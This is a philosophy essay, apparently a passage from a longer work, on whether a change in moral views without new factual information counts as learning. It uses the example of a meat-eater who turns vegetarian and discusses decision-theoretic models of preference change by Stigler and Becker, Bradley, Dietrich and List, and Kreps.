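# Whether changes in moral views involve learning something new

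## The question and the distinctions it needs

A moral view is a person's judgement that something is right, wrong, good or bad, together with the concern that goes with it. People often change a moral view because they acquire factual information, meaning information about the world that one can state without moral words. For example, a donor stops admiring a charity when she learns that the director keeps half the money. Other changes happen without any new factual information. Philosophers, decision theorists and moral psychologists disagree about whether the person in these cases has learned anything or has merely become different.

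### Ruth's change of view

Ruth has known for years how farmers keep pigs and hens, including the crates and the crowding, and she has eaten meat throughout. She now thinks eating it is wrong. She hasn't read an exposé or visited a farm, and her beliefs about the animals and how her shopping affects them haven't changed.

At least five things may have happened. The description may be mistaken, and Ruth did learn a new fact, perhaps from a passing remark, since forgotten, about how a sow behaves when she cannot build a nest. Or Ruth may have drawn an inference from what she already believed. She has always thought it wrong to make a dog suffer for a small pleasure, and that pigs suffer much as dogs do, but she did not connect the two thoughts until last month.

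Or Ruth may have come to see the old facts in a new way. She used to see the crate as a piece of farm equipment, and now she sees it as a place where an animal cannot turn round. Part of this change is in salience, meaning whether a feature that a person already knows about plays any part in forming her preferences. Or she may have started to feel pity or disgust at the meat counter, where she used to feel nothing. Or a weight may have changed, meaning how much one consideration counts against others in a person's judgement. Ruth always granted that the animals' suffering counted for something against taste, price and habit, and now it counts for more.

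Several of these may occur together, and Ruth may be unable to tell them apart. But some are better candidates for learning than others, where learning means a change that improves a person's grasp of something and does not merely happen to her. A sound inference is a strong candidate, while a stomach illness that leaves Ruth disgusted by meat is a very weak one, even if she afterwards says that eating meat is wrong.

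Ruth's case raises two separate questions. Can a person's values change while her factual information stays the same? If they can, do the usual explanations of such a change explain it? Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, an essay defending the claim that human values are malleable, describes Anna, a woman much like Ruth. Anna ate meat until her values about the moral standing of animals changed, and then she became a vegetarian. The change in her values explains the change in her diet, but it doesn't explain why her values changed. "Her weights shifted" and "she came to feel differently" may likewise be restatements, meaning supposed explanations that only redescribe what they were meant to explain.

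Ruth's disagreement with her earlier self resembles a disagreement between two people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* describes two people who agree that capital punishment has no general deterrent value but disagree about whether it is ever justified, because one of them thinks it fits certain crimes whatever its consequences. Some philosophers infer from the persistence of such disputes that there is no moral fact to know. *Moral Epistemology* replies that other explanations must be ruled out first, including hidden disagreement about non-moral facts and influences that distort judgement, such as a personal stake in the answer. Both apply to Ruth. When she ate meat every day, she had a stake in thinking it permissible, which gives some reason to trust her later view over her earlier one. But the later Ruth may also have a stake in her view if, say, her new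 friends are all vegetarians.

### Fundamental and derived values

Whether values can change without new information depends on which values one means. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in a short book on preference change, start with a lottery example. Someone holds a ticket in each hand and offers a player either one. At first she has no preference, but as soon as she learns that the ticket in the left hand is the winning one, she prefers it.

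The arithmetic shows where the change occurs. Strohmaier and Messerli put the player's initial probability that the left ticket wins at 0.001 per cent. The ticket bears the number 12345, and her probability that it wins, given that 12345 is the winning number, is 99.999 per cent. When she hears that 12345 has come up, she adopts this conditional probability as her new one, a step known as conditioning. Decision theorists measure what a ticket is worth to her by its expected utility, which (if a losing ticket is worth nothing) is:

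expected utility of the ticket = probability that it wins × utility of the prize

Suppose that the prize has a utility of 100,000 units. The left ticket's expected utility then goes from 1 to 99,999. The probability has changed, and the 100,000 has not. The player wanted to win before she heard the number and wants to win just as much afterwards. Her wish for the left ticket is a derived value, something that a person values because of a more fundamental value and a factual belief. Her wish to win is, at least by comparison, a fundamental value, something that she values without deriving it from other values and factual beliefs. (If she wants to win only for the sake of what money buys, the fundamental value lies further down.)

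The two kinds of change can look exactly alike from outside. In another of Strohmaier and Messerli's examples, a student is deciding whether to apply to a university. She gives herself a 0.4 chance of admission. Counting the effort of applying, admission is worth 20 to her and rejection −10, while not applying is worth 0. Applying therefore has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, so she decides to apply. If she then learns that her chance is only 0.3, the expected utility falls to −1 and she gives up the idea, which is a derived change. If instead her chance stays at 0.4 but she comes to care less about getting in, so that admission is worth only 10, the expected utility falls to −2. She again gives up the idea, but she has learned nothing about the university. Her parents, who see only that she hasn't applied, can't tell which change occurred, and neither can Ruth's friends,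 who see only that she has stopped buying meat.

Strohmaier and Messerli offer two marks of a fundamental value and expect them to coincide in a mind that works well. The first is justification. If a person is asked repeatedly why she prefers something, she eventually reaches a preference for which she has no further preference to cite. The second is what philosophers call grounding, a non-causal, one-way relation in which one mental state determines another. Knowing what a person values is not enough to tell which of her values are fundamental. Two believers may both want to do good and to obey God, and both think that God commands the good. One wants to obey God because she wants to do good, while the other wants to do good because she wants to obey God. They may behave identically for years, until one of them loses her faith. A value can also be both fundamental and derived, as when a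 citizen prefers democracy for its own sake and also because she thinks it limits corruption.

Not everyone accepts that there are fundamental values. The decision theorist Richard Bradley has pointed out that even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli answer that if every preference rested on another, the chain would either go on forever, which no finite brain could store, or return to its starting point, which would make the justification circular. The storage argument is strong, but the circularity argument is weaker, because a person's values may support one another without any of them coming first. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that even if values do support one another in this way, a change can still begin with what someone wants and spread through the network. Ruth's case can be described this way.

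Ruth may be an exception to their claim that a derived preference changes only because some information or some more fundamental preference has changed. The claim is true of a person who has already drawn every conclusion that her beliefs and values support. But if Ruth has only now connected what she thinks about dogs with what she knows about pigs, her derived view of meat has changed even though she has received no information and her opposition to cruelty has not changed. The standard division into new facts and new fundamental values does not obviously cover her case.

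### Information as a cause and information as a reason

New information can change what a person values without teaching her that she should value something else. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of someone who has always been outgoing and keen on social events, but loses her taste for company after a letter tells her that a loved one has died. The change would not have happened without that information. It is still a change in fundamental preference, because the news did not affect her taste for company by way of anything else she wanted.

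This case differs from the lottery in how the information relates to the new preference. A player who wants to win can give "The left ticket has won" as a reason for taking the left ticket. "My brother is dead" is not a reason to think dinner parties less worth attending, unless the brother's company was what made them worth attending, in which case the lost taste would be derived. The mourner can mention the death to explain why she stays at home, but that would not show that the parties had got worse. Information can therefore cause a change in values without being a reason for it, so a change that follows new information is not necessarily a lesson.

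A value is fundamental if it is not derived from other values. It can still change when the person learns something new, just as it can after a head injury. Some economists have used a stricter notion, counting a preference as intrinsic only if nothing the person could learn would change it. Bradley doubts that human beings have any such preferences, and he may well be right.

Suppose the letter had come to Ruth, and in the months after her brother's death she could no longer bear the thought of killing an animal for food. Factual information would have caused her new view, but that information would have no bearing on pigs. She might still have learned something. Grief might have made her attend to something about death that she had known but passed over, or it might only have made her squeamish. What caused her view to change is a separate question from whether she came to understand anything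 better.

### Preferences and moral views

For historical reasons, much of the formal work on changing values uses preferences, meaning rankings of one option over another, to stand in for values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces how economists, who had once explained choices by the amount of pleasure people expected from them, came to distrust that idea. Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure amounts of pleasure accurately and that social scientists should make do with rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to go further and define preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to construct a numerical utility scale from a person's rankings, so theorists could use numbers again without relying on the psychology of pleasure.

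The theory could not help with Ruth at all if we accepted Samuelson's proposal. If "she prefers beans to beef" only means that she picks beans, it cannot explain why she picks them, and Strohmaier and Messerli reject the behavioural reading for this reason. They treat preferences as states of mind that cause choices. Moral views are like preferences in this sense in several ways. They too can be derived or fundamental, and information can change them either by causing the change or by giving a reason for it. A change in one can also force changes in others. Someone who ranks Bowie above Britney Spears and Britney Spears above the Bee Gees cannot move the Bee Gees to the top and leave everything else as it was. Similarly, Ruth has condemned bacon, so she will have to think about whether leather is wrong too.

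Moral views lack other features of preferences. A preference compares two things and applies only to the person who has it, whereas Ruth's view that eating meat is wrong makes no comparison and applies to other people too. If she merely preferred beans, she would have no reason to object to her neighbour's roast. R. M. Hare made this wider application central to his account of moral language. On his theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* summarises, calling an action wrong commits a person to judging every relevantly similar action wrong, whoever does it and whenever. A moral view can also conflict with a person's preferences about food, since Ruth may judge that eating the roast is wrong but still want it badly and eat it.

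The largest difference between factual beliefs and preferences is whether a mismatch with the world makes them wrong. Elizabeth Anscombe compared two uses of one list of groceries. An inventory is wrong if it does not match what is in the shop, but if a shopping list does not match, the shop's contents have to change and the list is not at fault. Factual beliefs are like inventories, and preferences are like shopping lists. Philosophers disagree about which of the two a moral view resembles, and their answers affect what it could mean for Ruth to have learned something.

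Cognitivism is the view that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. On this view, Ruth has replaced one belief with another, and if there are moral truths, she may have learned one.

Expressivism is the view that moral judgements express attitudes or plans rather than describe facts. On this view, Ruth has moved from tolerating something to opposing it. Whether that counts as learning depends on whether one attitude can improve on another without matching a moral fact more closely. Expressivists have tried in several ways to show that it can.

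### Whether a new value is itself a new fact

All this assumes that one can tell a change in factual information from a change in values, which some people doubt. On an online forum, one participant asked another which arguments had changed his fundamental values, rather than just giving him new facts that changed how he applied them. The other replied that he did not really believe in fundamental values and that everything looked to him like new facts. Falling in love, with a person or a piece of music, could look like learning a new fact about the world.

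*We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought*, an online essay, presents a related thesis. As one commenter restates its central claim, our brains represent the world as if it contained a thing called "our values" and try to learn about it as they learn about anything else. The commenter finds this strange because, if he tries something hoping it will be excellent and it disappoints him, he thinks he has learned about what he tried and not about his values. He has never eaten escamoles, the ant larvae served in Mexico, and asks whether, if he tries them and likes them, he will have liked them all along.

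There are therefore at least three ways to describe what happens when someone tries the food: he discovers a fact about it, discovers a liking he already had, or acquires a new liking. Ammann resists the idea that people only ever uncover values they already held. She counts a change of values as genuine only if the person could have gone another way, and treats an inevitable development as the unfolding of something latent. Her main argument is that people have limited minds and keep meeting situations they have never thought of, so they cannot already have held a view about them. This argument works well for escamoles but poorly for Ruth, because she has had the farms in mind for years and could have disapproved of them for just as long without noticing.

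In one sense Ruth obviously has a new fact, namely that she now thinks eating meat is wrong, and she can report it without making a moral claim. But this fact is the result of the change, so she could not have based the change on it. If the forum participant counts it as new information, the claim that values never change without new information becomes true by definition. A serious version of the claim has to name some other fact, one that Ruth learned beforehand and that would lead a person with her old values to her new view. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker accepted a demand of this kind in 1977, when they set out to explain even addiction and fashion without supposing that anyone's basic tastes had changed.

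## Explaining every change by new facts

According to a view long popular among economists, people's fundamental values stay fixed, and apparent changes in them are responses to new information or circumstances. Someone who holds this view cannot explain a person's change of moral view by saying "she just changed" and has to look for what she learned or how her circumstances changed.

### A Ruth who doubts that animals suffer

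The view works well for a slightly different Ruth, who is unsure whether pigs and hens can suffer at all. Suppose that a meat meal is worth 2 to her, compared with what she would otherwise eat, and that causing suffering costs 10. If p is her probability that the animals suffer, then

expected value of eating the meal = 2 − 10p

and going without meat is worth 0. At p = 0.1 the meal has an expected value of 1, so she eats it. At p = 0.9 the expected value is −7, so she doesn't. The balance tips at p = 0.2, and the 2 and the 10 stay the same throughout.

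Evidence can take her from one probability to the other. By Bayes's rule, she multiplies her odds that animals suffer by how many times more likely the evidence is if they do than if they don't. She starts at odds of 1 to 9. A finding that is nine times more likely if animals suffer brings her to even odds, where the meal is worth −3 and she has already stopped eating meat. A second, independent finding of the same strength brings her to 9 to 1, or p = 0.9. She may now say with real feeling that eating meat is wrong, but her new view is derived, and her opposition to suffering is as strong as before. If the findings are sound, she has learned something.

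The original Ruth never doubted that the animals suffer, so this explanation doesn't apply to her. But defenders of fixed values have other explanations, and the best known come from two Chicago economists.

### How Stigler and Becker keep tastes fixed

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) claimed that tastes, by which they meant fundamental preferences, are stable and largely shared. The title is a Latin saying that there is no disputing about tastes, and people usually take it to mean that an argument must stop once two people find that they simply like different things. Stigler and Becker instead took it to mean that nobody argues about tastes for the same reason that nobody argues about the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and are the same for everyone. They admitted that no logical proof could establish their claim, and offered it as a working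 hypothesis for economists to judge by its results.

Their first step was to change what the preferences are about. In the older theory, people get utility from the goods they buy. In Stigler and Becker's theory, a household combines goods with time and skill to produce the things it really wants, which they called commodities:

U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Zᵢ = fᵢ(goods, time, skills, other inputs)

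Here U is the household's utility, each Z is a commodity, and each f is a household production function, which gives the amount of the commodity the household gets from its inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the motive for this step with a choice between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks. A person's preference depends on whether she wants to heat a room, build a shelter or carve a sculpture. If she stops buying wood after installing a gas boiler, she still wants warmth as much as before.

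Commodities such as warmth are not sold by the unit, so they have no market price. They do have a shadow price, which is what one more unit costs the household in goods and time. The shadow price can fall even when shop prices stay the same, because a more skilled household gets more out of the same inputs. The household then consumes more of the commodity, as it would buy more of anything that got cheaper, even though U has not changed.

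Music is their main example. The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that his taste stays the same and his skill grows. He produces "music appreciation" from his time and his musical training, and every hour of listening adds to the training. The shadow price of one more unit is

(value of an hour ÷ units of appreciation gained from one more hour) − value of the time that today's listening saves later

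The value of the training is subtracted because listening today is partly an investment. Suppose an hour of the listener's time is worth 20 dollars. As a beginner he gets one unit of appreciation from an hour, and the training is worth 5 dollars to him, so the unit costs him 15. Twenty years later he gets four units from an hour. The training is now worth only 1 dollar a unit, since he has fewer years left to use it, and a unit costs him 4. He consumes far more appreciation than before, although he wants it no more than he did. He may not spend more hours on music, because each hour now yields so much. Stigler and Becker show that his hours are more likely to grow if his demand is elastic, meaning that the quantity he wants responds strongly to the price.

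With heroin, the commodity is "euphoria", and each use instead reduces the user's capacity to get euphoria from the drug later. The shadow price of euphoria therefore rises and he consumes less of it, but he may still take more heroin. Suppose a dose gives him 10 units of euphoria at first and only 5 later. If he responds to the doubled shadow price by cutting back from 10 units to 8, he needs 1.6 doses instead of one. His heroin use rises like this when his demand for euphoria is inelastic. People commonly suppose that addiction causes inelastic demand, but Stigler and Becker conclude that the causation is reversed.

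The arithmetic shows only that heroin use could grow without any change in taste, not that it actually grows this way. Heroin acts directly on the brain, so if preferences are brain states, years of use would probably change the user's fundamental preferences.

Fashion looks like an even harder case, since the people who stopped wearing bustles had learned nothing new about them. Stigler and Becker answer that the commodity here is social distinction, which a person earns by spotting early what others will soon approve of. They write a person's distinction as the sum of a part her social environment gives her and a part she contributes. When her neighbours buy new clothes, the first part shrinks, and she has to buy new clothes too to keep her place. Her wish for distinction is constant, but last year's dress no longer produces any. The account also makes sense of why fashions occur in things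 that other people can see and that owners soon replace. There is more fashion in furniture than in houses, for example, and none in car pistons.

Stigler and Becker treat advertising as a source of knowledge, "whether real or fancied", about what a product will do for its buyer. If an advertisement persuades someone that a necklace will bring her more prestige, she believes she can get more prestige for the same money. The model applies whether or not she is right. The theory is therefore broader than the claim that values stay fixed while people learn facts, because it also allows error and practice to change behaviour. The trained listener, for example, has learned how to listen but may not be able to state a single new fact.

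### Why they called changes of taste unilluminating

Stigler and Becker called the older account of the music lover "unilluminating". If tastes can change freely, an economist can explain any behaviour by supposing that they did. By contrast, economic theory predicts that people will buy less of a thing when its price rises. Stigler and Becker claimed that assumptions about changing or differing tastes had never illuminated any significant behaviour, and that economists had used them as a "convenient crutch" when their analysis got stuck.

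They also objected that such explanations end the economist's inquiry. An economist who arrives at a difference in tastes leaves the problem to psychologists or anthropologists, whereas one who assumes that tastes are fixed has to keep looking. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016), a survey of economists' attempts to deal with unstable preferences, reports a related argument that Becker made with Robert Michael in 1973. They thought that no social science had a developed theory of how preferences form, so a model that allowed preferences to change would fit any observation and leave it unclear why or how they had changed.

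This is a good objection to saying only that Ruth stopped eating meat because her tastes changed. But it counts more against careless appeals to changing values than against the idea that values change. It would not apply to a theory of when and how values change if that theory ruled some changes out. Jacobs thinks economists now have several useful models of preference formation and that Michael and Becker's claim is no longer defensible.

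The complaint also applies to theories with fixed tastes. Jacobs points out that a theorist can fit any sequence of choices to stable preferences after the fact if the preferences are complicated enough. When behaviour changes, the theorist looks for something else that changed at about the same time and writes it into the utility function. This is often sensible, since a person who buys ice cream in July and winter boots in January need not have changed her tastes. But if the theorist finds nothing, he can still suppose that something unobservable changed. Jacobs's prime example is Stigler and Becker's human capital, which in the case of music is the listener's accumulated skill. Nobody measures music capital directly, and an economist who infers it from the hours someone spends listening cannot then use it to explain those hours.

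### Bradley's three models

Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares theories that allow progressively more of a person's mind to change. The most restrictive is classical conditioning, the step that the lottery player took when she heard the winning number. If P is a person's old probability, Q her new one, and E what she has learned, then for any proposition X

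Q(X) = P(X | E)

When a person learns E, her new probability for X is her old probability for X given E. Her preferences change only because she has new information, and her underlying beliefs and desires stay the same.

Jeffrey conditioning, which takes its name from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, also allows changes in her prior beliefs, the ones she brings to the evidence. It does not require her to become certain of anything. Divide the possibilities into cases A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. If her probabilities for the cases shift, the rest of her beliefs follow:

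Q(X) = Σ P(X | Aᵢ) × Q(Aᵢ)

Suppose Ruth gives a probability of only 0.1 to the claim that pigs suffer. She thinks a vet would find signs of chronic stress in a sow with probability 0.8 if pigs suffer and 0.3 if they don't, so she expects such a finding with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.35. If she comes to think that 0.1 was far too low and moves to 0.9, the probability of the finding rises to 0.75. The formula does not require an observation to have caused the move, and she may only have decided that she had been too sceptical. So even if her desires stay fixed, a change in her view need not begin with a new fact.

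Generalised conditioning lets desires change too. In Jeffrey's decision theory, desires attach to propositions just as beliefs do, and the desirability of a proposition is roughly how welcome the news of its truth would be. Let V be a person's old desirabilities and W her new ones. Her beliefs follow Jeffrey's formula, and her desires follow this one:

W(X) = Σ Q(Aᵢ | X) × [W(Aᵢ) + V(X and Aᵢ) − V(Aᵢ)]

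The bracketed term is the new desirability of a case plus the difference that X made to that case's desirability before the change. The formula averages this term over the cases, using her new probabilities for them given X. If no case has become more or less desirable, W(Aᵢ) equals V(Aᵢ), the bracketed term reduces to V(X and Aᵢ), and any change in the desirability of X comes from her beliefs. If one case has also become certain, the formula reduces to classical conditioning. The more permissive model therefore contains the stricter ones as special cases.

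The original Ruth needs the most permissive one. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure, both before and after, that an animal suffers for her meal. There are three cases: she eats meat and an animal suffers for it, she eats meat and none does, or she doesn't eat meat. Suppose the desirability of the first case falls from 1 to −8, while the other two stay at 2 and 0, so the suffering used to take only 1 off the value of the meal. The last two terms in the bracket cancel because the two cases in which she eats already include her eating. The desirability of eating meat used to be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05 and is now 0.95 × (−8) + 0.05 × 2 = −7.5.

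The calculation takes the fall from 1 to −8 as an input, so it gives the consequences for Ruth's other preferences but doesn't explain why the fall happened. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, treats changes of preference as judgements in which a person makes up her mind, not as the mechanical product of intrinsic desires and information. That fits Ruth better than the assumption of fixed tastes, but it leaves open what she was judging and whether she judged well. Grüne-Yanoff, in *Preference change and conservatism*, criticises the Bayesian model as unrealistic and argues that it neglects an important mechanism of change.

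Bradley's objection to Stigler and Becker doesn't depend on his own model being complete. He argues that a theorist who keeps tastes fixed may have to suppose changes in belief that are just as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace, and no better constrained by the evidence. For example, if Ruth had always given suffering a weight of 10, she would have eaten meat only while her probability that animals suffer was below 0.2. A defender of fixed values who keeps both the 10 and the 2 must say that for years she privately doubted something she told everyone she believed, and that the doubt disappeared last month for no reason anyone can name. This is no more informative than saying that her values changed, and in Ruth's case it is less believable.

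### Dividing the options more finely

A theorist can maintain that values stay fixed by describing the options in more detail. Suppose Ruth used to prefer pork to beans and now prefers beans. The theorist replaces "eating pork" with several more specific outcomes, such as eating pork and enjoying it, or eating pork and lying awake ashamed, and assumes that Ruth has always ranked these outcomes in the same order. On this account, eating pork is a gamble that could lead to any of them, and if Ruth now turns it down, she must have learned that the bad outcomes are more likely than she thought.

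*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List 2010) accepts that this strategy explains some changes but denies that it works in general. One problem is that Bayesian learning requires Ruth to have given every relevant outcome a probability above zero from the start. If an outcome had never occurred to her, she has no probability for evidence to raise. If she gave it a probability of zero, it stays at zero whatever she learns, because Bayes's rule multiplies by the old probability. The strategy therefore cannot describe a person who thinks of an outcome for the first time.

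Another problem is that a person with fixed preferences who only gains information has no reason to guard against her later choices. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts that he will want the wine once he is inside. Ruth might likewise avoid a barbecue in her first month without meat. If only information could change her mind, she would expect any change of mind at the barbecue to be an improvement by her own standards, so she would have no reason to stay away.

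Dietrich and List also argue that many informational changes would be irreversible, because learning keeps narrowing the set of outcomes that a person thinks possible. Some changes could still be reversed, since evidence can shift probabilities without ruling anything out, and later evidence can shift them back. But if Ruth disapproves of meat at home, approves of it at her parents' table and disapproves again on the train back, she is unlikely to have met new evidence on every journey. The theorist could account for her changes by adding outcomes for each setting, but the number of outcomes would become enormous.

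They consider complexity the main drawback of interpreting people in this way. Economists like fixed preferences because the assumption is simple. But if keeping that assumption means attributing to Ruth beliefs and preferences about a vast number of finely described outcomes, doing so simplifies the theory of her values only by making the theory of her mind enormously complicated.

The example of shame has a further problem. Ruth now expects to lie awake if she eats pork, and last year she wouldn't have. Her prediction is correct, but only because she has come to disapprove of eating pork, so it can't explain why she disapproves. The theorist could instead distinguish "eating pork, which is wrong" from "eating pork, which is permissible", and say that Ruth has learned which of these she faces. Some cognitivists would welcome that, but nobody can state what she has learned without moral words,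 so it isn't the factual information the theorist promised.

Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, collect changes that seem to involve more than information. A businessman survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity. Someone with racist preferences loses them after bonding with a neighbour of another race. The neighbour is a weak example, because people who get to know their neighbours usually learn a good deal about them, including that some of their own beliefs were false. Their example of a poor person who gradually becomes rich and stops caring about anything to do with poverty is better. She may still remember everything she knew about being poor. If she has changed without new information about poverty, then Ruth may have changed without new information about farms. But the example also suggests that such a change need not be learning,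 since few people would say that the newly rich person has learned something by ceasing to care.

A defender of fixed preferences has another option, which Dietrich and List consider more promising. He can say that a person has stable preferences about the options as she perceives them, and that her perception changes. For example, someone who can't tell a café latte from a flat white is indifferent between them until she notices the difference. But he is then no longer explaining every change by new facts.

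### Kreps and the case for changing motives

Economists still dispute this. In his 2023 book *Arguing About Tastes*, David Kreps urges his colleagues to stop assuming that tastes are fixed and to model changes in intrinsic motivation, by which he means people doing things because they enjoy them, because they have come to care about other people's welfare, or because they are disposed to follow a social norm. In a December 2025 review, *David M. Kreps, Arguing About Tastes*, Grüne-Yanoff sets out Kreps's case and finds only part of it convincing.

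In one of Kreps's models, Joseph Stiglitz wants Kreps to give a well-prepared lecture, and he can offer a fee and threaten a financial penalty. If only money mattered, a deal with both would produce the right amount of effort, but nobody fines honorary speakers. Kreps suggests that the threat would weaken the speaker's own wish to do a good job, perhaps so much that the host would do better without the threat. Economists call this crowding out. A small fine can likewise remove people's sense of obligation without being large enough to replace it as an incentive.

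Kreps also borrows from the economics of identity. An employee may see working late as loyalty to her firm but, as a parent, see it as disloyalty to her family. Kreps writes her utility as u(x; i), the value to her of situation x when she thinks of herself as having identity i. The same approach could describe Ruth, who might have enjoyed bacon for years as a farmer's daughter and objected to it once she thought of herself mainly as someone who looks after animals.

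Grüne-Yanoff finds Kreps persuasive against economists who think changes in motives don't matter for their subject. Whether stock options lead employees to care about their firm and whether bonuses make nurses less devoted are economic questions, and they are hard even to ask if motives are assumed to be fixed. He is less persuaded that Kreps has broken with Stigler and Becker. The function u(x; i) can stay fixed while the identity i varies, just as the music lover's utility function stays fixed while his skill varies. Kreps criticises Becker for saving stable preferences by adding arguments to the utility function, but it is not clear that Kreps does anything different.

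Grüne-Yanoff also doubts whether Kreps can keep intrinsic and extrinsic motives apart. If a person works late because it fits the norms of an identity she has accepted, the fit itself looks rather like a reward she expects. The formal models show only that motives could change in the way Kreps describes. For evidence that they do, Kreps often relies on what he calls "casual empiricism", a mixture of common sense and unsystematic observation. Grüne-Yanoff does not accept this as a substitute for systematic evidence.

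His most general objection is that mainstream economists mostly restrict themselves to observing choices, and infinitely many combinations of belief and desire fit any given choice. An economist who saw only the two Ruths' shopping, like the university applicant's parents, could not tell whether a belief or a desire had changed. Suppose the doubtful Ruth's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while the weight she gives to suffering stays at 10, and the original Ruth's weight rises from 1 to 10 while her probability stays at 0.9. Both eat meat before the change and stop afterwards. Observing a wider range of choices would help, because only the doubtful Ruth would now accept different odds on what a study of pigs will find. Asking them would also help, but many economists distrust answers that have no consequences for the person giving them.

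### What fixed values can explain about the original Ruth

Ruth's beliefs about the animals have not changed, so a defender of fixed values must either deny this or find some change in her circumstances. Denying it is sometimes right, since people forget where they learned things. But the defender needs evidence of the forgotten fact other than Ruth's change of view.

Changes in circumstances can explain much of what Ruth does. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure that an animal suffers for her meal, and she gives that suffering a weight of 1.5, so its expected weight is 1.425. While meat is worth 2 more to her than the alternative, she eats it. Then a friend teaches her to cook beans well, and the advantage of meat falls to 1. She stops eating meat, though neither her values nor her beliefs about animals have changed. Stigler and Becker would add that age matters. An older cook has built up skills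 suited to meat and has fewer years in which to benefit from new ones, so we would expect younger people to change their diets more readily even if everyone's values were the same.

But Ruth has also come to think that eating meat is wrong, for her neighbour as much as for herself. A good recipe for beans may have helped her reach this view, because someone who no longer wants bacon has less to lose by condemning it. Her friends' approval may also have helped, if vegetarian opinions now bring status as clothes do. These are possible causes of her new view, and a defender of fixed values is right to insist that people look for them, but neither is a reason to hold it. If they were the only causes, Ruth would have changed her mind without learning anything about whether eating meat is wrong.

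Fixed-value models also can't explain Ruth's change if she has only now connected what she thought about dogs with what she knew about pigs. If she had been 95 per cent sure all along and had always counted suffering as a loss of 10, the models predict that she would have given up meat years ago.

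## Changing one's view by reasoning from what one already knew

The fixed-value models get Ruth wrong because they assume she had already drawn every conclusion her beliefs supported. Decision theorists usually assume this for convenience, but no actual person has drawn every such conclusion. Someone can know the rules of chess perfectly and still not know whether White can force a win from a given position. If she works it out, she has learned something without receiving any new information about chess or the board.

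*Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2026) discusses an experiment by Esponda and Vespa that shows how hard it can be to see a consequence of known facts. A participant and two computers vote on whether a hidden colour is red or blue, which are equally likely, and she wins 20 dollars if the majority is right. She gets a hint that is correct two times in three. The computers see the colour. If it is red, both vote red, and if it is blue, each votes blue with probability 2/3 and otherwise red. Her vote matters only when the computers disagree, and they can disagree only when the colour is blue. She should therefore ignore the hint and always vote blue. The participants knew these rules, but 80 per cent of them still didn't vote this way after 40 rounds.

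### Probabilities that change through thinking

The statistician I. J. Good called probabilities that change through thinking alone "dynamic", and he used chess to illustrate them. A player might give a move a 50 per cent chance of winning, analyse it for ten minutes and then give it 90 per cent, while the pieces stay where they were. Standard probability theory has no room for this. If A implies B, the theory requires that

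P(B) ≥ P(A)

from the start, whether or not anyone has noticed the implication. A person who hasn't noticed it may give A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. When she does notice, at least one of the two numbers has to change.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin describe this kind of change formally. When a person updates on an event, she learns that some possibilities are not the case and discards them. For example, someone who learns that it is too cold outside for rain can discard that possibility, so for her precipitation then implies snow. When she updates on an implication, she realises that if one statement is true, another must be, and she may not discard any possibilities.

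Their example comes from an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, who studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and most of them thought it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist".

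Piermont and Zuazo-Garin propose to detect such mistakes with bets. A person perceives that A implies B if, whenever she already wins on B, she would pay nothing to win on A as well. Someone who makes the mistake about Linda would pay extra to win on "bank teller and feminist" in addition to "bank teller". Once she sees the mistake, she stops paying extra. She still thinks Linda may be a feminist bank teller, or only a feminist, or only a bank teller. The only difference is that she now counts the feminist bank teller as a bank teller.

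This helps answer those who explain every change by new facts. They could object that Ruth did learn a fact, namely that her beliefs about dogs and pigs have a certain consequence. But factual information rules out some way the world might have been, and when Ruth sees that one belief follows from others, she doesn't rule out anything she had thought possible about farms, pigs or shops.

The model has limits as an account of Ruth's reasoning. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's definition counts a change as updating on an implication whenever the person keeps all the implications she already perceived. The new implication does not have to be valid, so the definition includes someone who talks herself into a fallacy, even though she has learned nothing. It excludes someone who held a general rule without reservation and gives it up because she dislikes what it implies. Nobody could settle a bet on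 whether eating meat is wrong, so the betting test works only for the factual part of Ruth's reasoning.

### Ruth's three beliefs

Before her change of view, Ruth believed three things:

- Causing severe suffering for a small pleasure is wrong.
- Buying meat causes severe suffering for a small pleasure.
- Buying meat is not wrong.

Philosophers call these three claims an inconsistent triad because any two can be true together, but all three cannot. For short, we can call them the principle, the factual belief and the permission.

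Ruth isn't certain of any of them. Suppose that she has a credence, or degree of confidence, of 0.9 in the principle and 0.9 in the factual belief. Each then has a 0.1 chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is 0.2 at most. The chance that both are true is at least 0.8, and if both are true, buying meat is wrong. Therefore

P(buying meat is wrong) ≥ 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8

The probability may be higher, since buying meat could also be wrong for some other reason, such as its effect on the climate.

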